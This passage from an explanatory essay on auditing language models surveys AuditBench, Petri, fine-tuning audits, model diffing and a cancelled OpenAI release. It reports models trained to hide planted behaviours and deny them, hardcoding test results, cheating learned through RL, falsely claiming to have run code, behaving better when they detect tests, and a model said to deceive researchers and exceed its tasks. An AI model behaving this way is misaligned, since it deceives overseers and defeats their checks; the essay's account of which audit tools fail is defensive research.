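The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models were trained with SFT on 3,000 conversations meant to show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained with SDF on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A second round of training, either weaker or stronger, then taught the models not to admit the behaviour. Before this, the models trained on documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger training cut both figures to about 2% or less. Nobody would have trained the phone company's assistant to deny being pushy, so asking it directly might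 sometimes work.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could write instructions for the audited model and talk with it, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit up to ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

Allowing the investigator ten guesses is generous. Every model tested also had a hidden tendency, so the results can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

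### Which tools helped

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5 |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
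| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best auditing tools all take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. The model may have learned to hide harmful tendencies in that role, but not when it continues a fragment of text or plays the user. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and collects the results.

When the model that praised Anthropic researchers had to write users' messages, it kept inventing people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated employees of different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker secrecy training. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed it. A phone company could try the same thing by having its assistant write customers' messages. If the invented customers were all confused pensioners, the company would have reason to check how the assistant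 treats pensioners.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave mixed results. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, conversation alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can label, succeeded in 8. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, succeeded in 14. But two of the helper-model tools succeeded in 15 without examining the model's internal activity.

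How a behaviour was planted affected the investigator's success at least as much as which tool it used. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. On that group, it did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with conversation alone.

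Raw text completion, the best tool overall, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate across all four equal-sized groups was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour can easily reproduce one when asked to continue a text. The phone company's assistant learned from conversations, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to it.

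These models may still be easier to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces, whereas a tendency that develops over long and varied training may be more diffuse. Also, none of the models went through RL that rewarded its hidden behaviour. However, Haiku 4.5 is only moderately capable at investigating by current standards, and a stronger model might use the same tools better.

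### Why good evidence may not help

The researchers also checked each tool's output for useful clues without involving an investigator. Tools that did well on this check often made no difference in a real audit.

The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the opening words of an answer, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model improved results largely by doing this work for the investigator.

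A tool can also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those without them, and half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead.

An investigator could look at the right clue and still fail to understand it. For the model that hardcoded test results, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. Recognising evidence for a behaviour that somebody has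 already named is much easier than working out what the behaviour is.

An audit therefore needs people or models with knowledge of the product. A former salesperson reading the phone company's transcripts might immediately recognize a problem in behavior that a general investigator would describe as "helpful and enthusiastic".

### Petri and the tendency nobody suspects

Petri, which Jose and Stastny used to measure misalignment, automates conversations with the tested model. As Anthropic describes it, a researcher writes a short instruction about a situation to explore. An auditor model invents the details, plays the users, simulates any software the tested model tries to use, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores each conversation for traits such as deception and sycophancy, so people can read the most worrying ones first.

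The first release tested 14 models with 111 instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181. Two auditor models each ran every instruction once, which made 362 conversations for each tested model. If a tendency appears in one of every thousand such conversations, then

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − 0.999³⁶² ≈ 30%

If none of the 181 situations can bring the tendency out, running them more often won't help.

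In AuditBench, the choice of situations affected what the investigator found. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified agreement with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 from conversation alone. For the model that withheld information to protect animals, the summaries lowered the count from 60 to 37. The researchers used Petri's first version with its standard instructions, many of which give a model an opportunity for sabotage. They note that these instructions were not designed to cover every kind of fault.

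The judge also has to score the behaviour as a fault. In *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026), the hidden tendencies were preferences for owls and for the soft drink Fanta, neither of which would score highly for deception or sabotage. The researchers therefore rewrote Petri's instructions and scoring to look for unexplained preferences, without mentioning owls or Fanta. Petri then found the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. So Petri can find an unsuspected tendency, as long as the auditors have thought to look for that general kind.

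More sessions would help, but they would also add false alarms. With a 37% chance per session, ten independent sessions would find the owl preference at least once about 99% of the time. If each session also had a 5% chance of reporting a preference in a clean model, at least one of ten sessions would give a false alarm about 40% of the time. Talaei and colleagues therefore report the share of successful sessions rather than treating a single success as detection.

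Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may then behave better than usual. Petri 2.0 introduced more realistic situations, which led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked on being tested. The same changes made some opportunities for misbehaviour so inconspicuous that models overlooked them, so a low score may mean only that the model didn't notice its chance. Anthropic, which has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, says version 3.0 has an add-on that can run tests with a product's real instructions and software. The company has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the results easier for outsiders to trust.

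The best example of an unsuspected tendency comes from AuditBench's own models. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model read 11,060 transcripts from the investigations and report anything odd other than the planted behaviours. Some of the audited models finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message too. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger secrecy training. The researchers traced it to a mistake in their training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst model, the rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

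The reader in that case had thousands of transcripts from varied conversations and no set list of faults to check for. The researchers had also kept the training data, so they could search it for a cause.

### Audits that can see the training data

A company that offers fine-tuning has the customer's training data and the model before and after training. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave all of this to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and scored the danger from 0 to 10. The training data for all eight harmful models had passed ordinary content moderation.

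The number of harmful models such an audit catches depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. The table gives the percentage of audits of harmful models that scored above the threshold.

| What the investigator could use | At 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with both models | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| The training data | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Both | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Both, and a standard safety test | 35.6 | 58.8 |
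| All tools except running code | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| All tools | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Access to the training data made the largest difference, because the investigator could use it to work out what to ask the models. In one dataset, 1% of the examples were bad, the same share as in the phone company's, and the investigator tended to miss them when it read only a few lines. It did better when other models summarised every part of the data for it. It had the least success with subliminal learning, where the training data consisted of number lists that contained almost no clues.

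The 56.2% result, at a 1% false-alarm rate, is less reliable than the results at a 5% rate. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm, and one more harmless model with a very high score is enough to raise the threshold. That probably explains why removing the ability to run code lowers the result from 56.2% to 4.2% at the 1% rate but hardly changes it at the 5% rate.

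Even a 1% false-alarm rate would cause problems for a large service. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, an audit with the headline rates would catch five or six and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in nineteen would be correct. The provider could use the audit to choose which jobs people should examine, but not to ban customers automatically.

When a second investigator reviewed ten repeated audits that had used the data and conversation, it caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same tools. Some of the original false alarms also reflected real problems. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and one harmless model, trained on a language with little available text, sometimes failed to refuse dangerous requests, which a customer would probably want to know.

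### Comparing a model before and after training

Without the data, an auditor who has both versions of a model can still look for what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the two versions on the same ordinary web text and compare their logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each next token:

change for a token = logit after training − logit before training

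At each position they note the tokens whose scores rose most, then count which tokens turn up most often across the whole text. A model trained on documents about cake gives "cake" a higher score even in text about something else, although it would hardly ever write the word there. In models with planted biases, the method pointed to more than a third of the biases without anyone searching for them specifically. On the phone company's assistant, words like "upgrade" and "unlimited" might top the list. An investigator could start from those words, though they wouldn't prove that the assistant misleads anyone.

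Talaei and colleagues magnify the change by attaching a small trainable prefix to the original model and training the prefix to imitate the suspect model. The prefix has too little capacity to copy every difference, so it tends to pick up the strongest consistent one, such as a preference for Fanta, but not the tendency to keep Fanta out of unrelated answers. Petri then found the Fanta preference in 100% of sessions instead of 33%, and the owl preference in 70% instead of 37%. On a Qwen model the gains were smaller, from 8% to 47% and from 12% to 40%. The researchers had planted these preferences with a method that is related to subliminal learning and suits this kind of prefix. They expect weaker results for poisoned data and backdoors.

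*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar approach to faults that nobody planted. It uses a small amount of extra training to make hidden behaviours more noticeable, including a Qwen model's tendency to claim it had run code when it had no means of doing so. The method could also distinguish seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B.

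A comparison can find only differences that appear on the text the auditor chooses. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods detected that a fine-tuned model had begun to give harmful advice. Both missed another model's unstated assumption that its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 test prompts. They instead detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as repetitive text, and an auditor could easily have ended the search after finding these.

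### Before RL and after it

An audit between SFT and RL can find a tendency while it is still easy to remove. The developer can delete the bad examples and repeat the SFT before RL rewards the behavior. But the tendency may be rare at that point, so scores from before RL can mislead. If the assistant is pushy in one reply out of 200, a test of 50 replies has a 22% chance of catching it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 replies. If RL then raises the rate of pushy replies to 60%, a test of five replies will catch it 99% of the time.

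This makes the later audit easier, and only the later audit can find what RL taught the model. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat from RL alone, so no audit of its SFT data would have found a cause. But a developer who finds a tendency in the final model can't tell from that model which stage of training caused it. Auditing with the same prompts before and after RL makes the cause much clearer.

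| Before RL | After RL | Likely explanation | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | RL strengthened an existing tendency | SFT examples and reward |
| Never seen | Common | RL discovered it, or the first audit was too short | Reward and RL tasks |
| Common | Common | An earlier step planted it and RL left it alone | SFT examples or original checkpoint |
| Common | Rare | RL trained it away where the auditor tested | Situations that RL did not cover |

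For the cases in the first two rows, a sensible next step would be to audit the reward signals, as OpenAI did for the goblins. None of the explanations is certain without a second training run, but the table could help a developer avoid cleaning 3,000 conversations when the problem is in the reward.

Talaei and colleagues provide a small example of the third row. They took a model with the hidden owl preference and trained it further with GRPO on school arithmetic. Its arithmetic score rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, while its preference for owls when asked about animals fell only slightly, from 94% to 92%. With the trained prefix, Petri detected the preference in every session before RL and in 28 of 30 afterwards. The RL was unrelated to owls, so this doesn't show how well the method would track a tendency that a reward was changing.

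RL could make the phone company's assistant pushy mainly with confused customers, so both audits would have to include the same kinds of customer and report the results for each kind separately.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Audits matter only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working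 without human help, where such faults do the most damage.

OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' unease, but this time it based its decision on the test results. Deception and overstepping are among the first things safety testers look for, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI will act on a known kind of fault than that its tests would find an unknown one.

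OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block the model before employees used it. Checking this early makes sense because a capable agent can do harm inside the company that built it. The check could also keep a faulty model from generating training data for its successors. The goblins seem to have reached GPT-5.5 through such data.

### Who has to check

OpenAI tested its own model. When a company fine-tunes someone else's model, it is less obvious who is responsible for checking the result. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A company that modifies such a model can become a provider itself.

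Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, whether a company counts as the provider of a model it has modified depends mainly on computing power. It counts as the provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, though the Commission calls this criterion indicative. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ operations for any other model.

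A company above the threshold has duties only for its modification. It must document its changes, including any new training data, and give information to businesses that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the modified model has systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

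The phone company would fall far below the one-third threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. The company's 3,000 conversations might contain 3 million tokens, and a million RL rollouts of a thousand tokens each would add about a billion. When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to cross the threshold.

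Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much somebody has added to a model's general abilities, but a poor measure of whether they have planted something harmful, since fewer than 200 examples were enough to do that in Countdown-Code. The original provider remains responsible for the model it released, but it can't audit what a customer does to downloaded weights. The Act's separate rules for finished products generally require a company to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but they don't require it to check whether an ordinary sales assistant is pushy.
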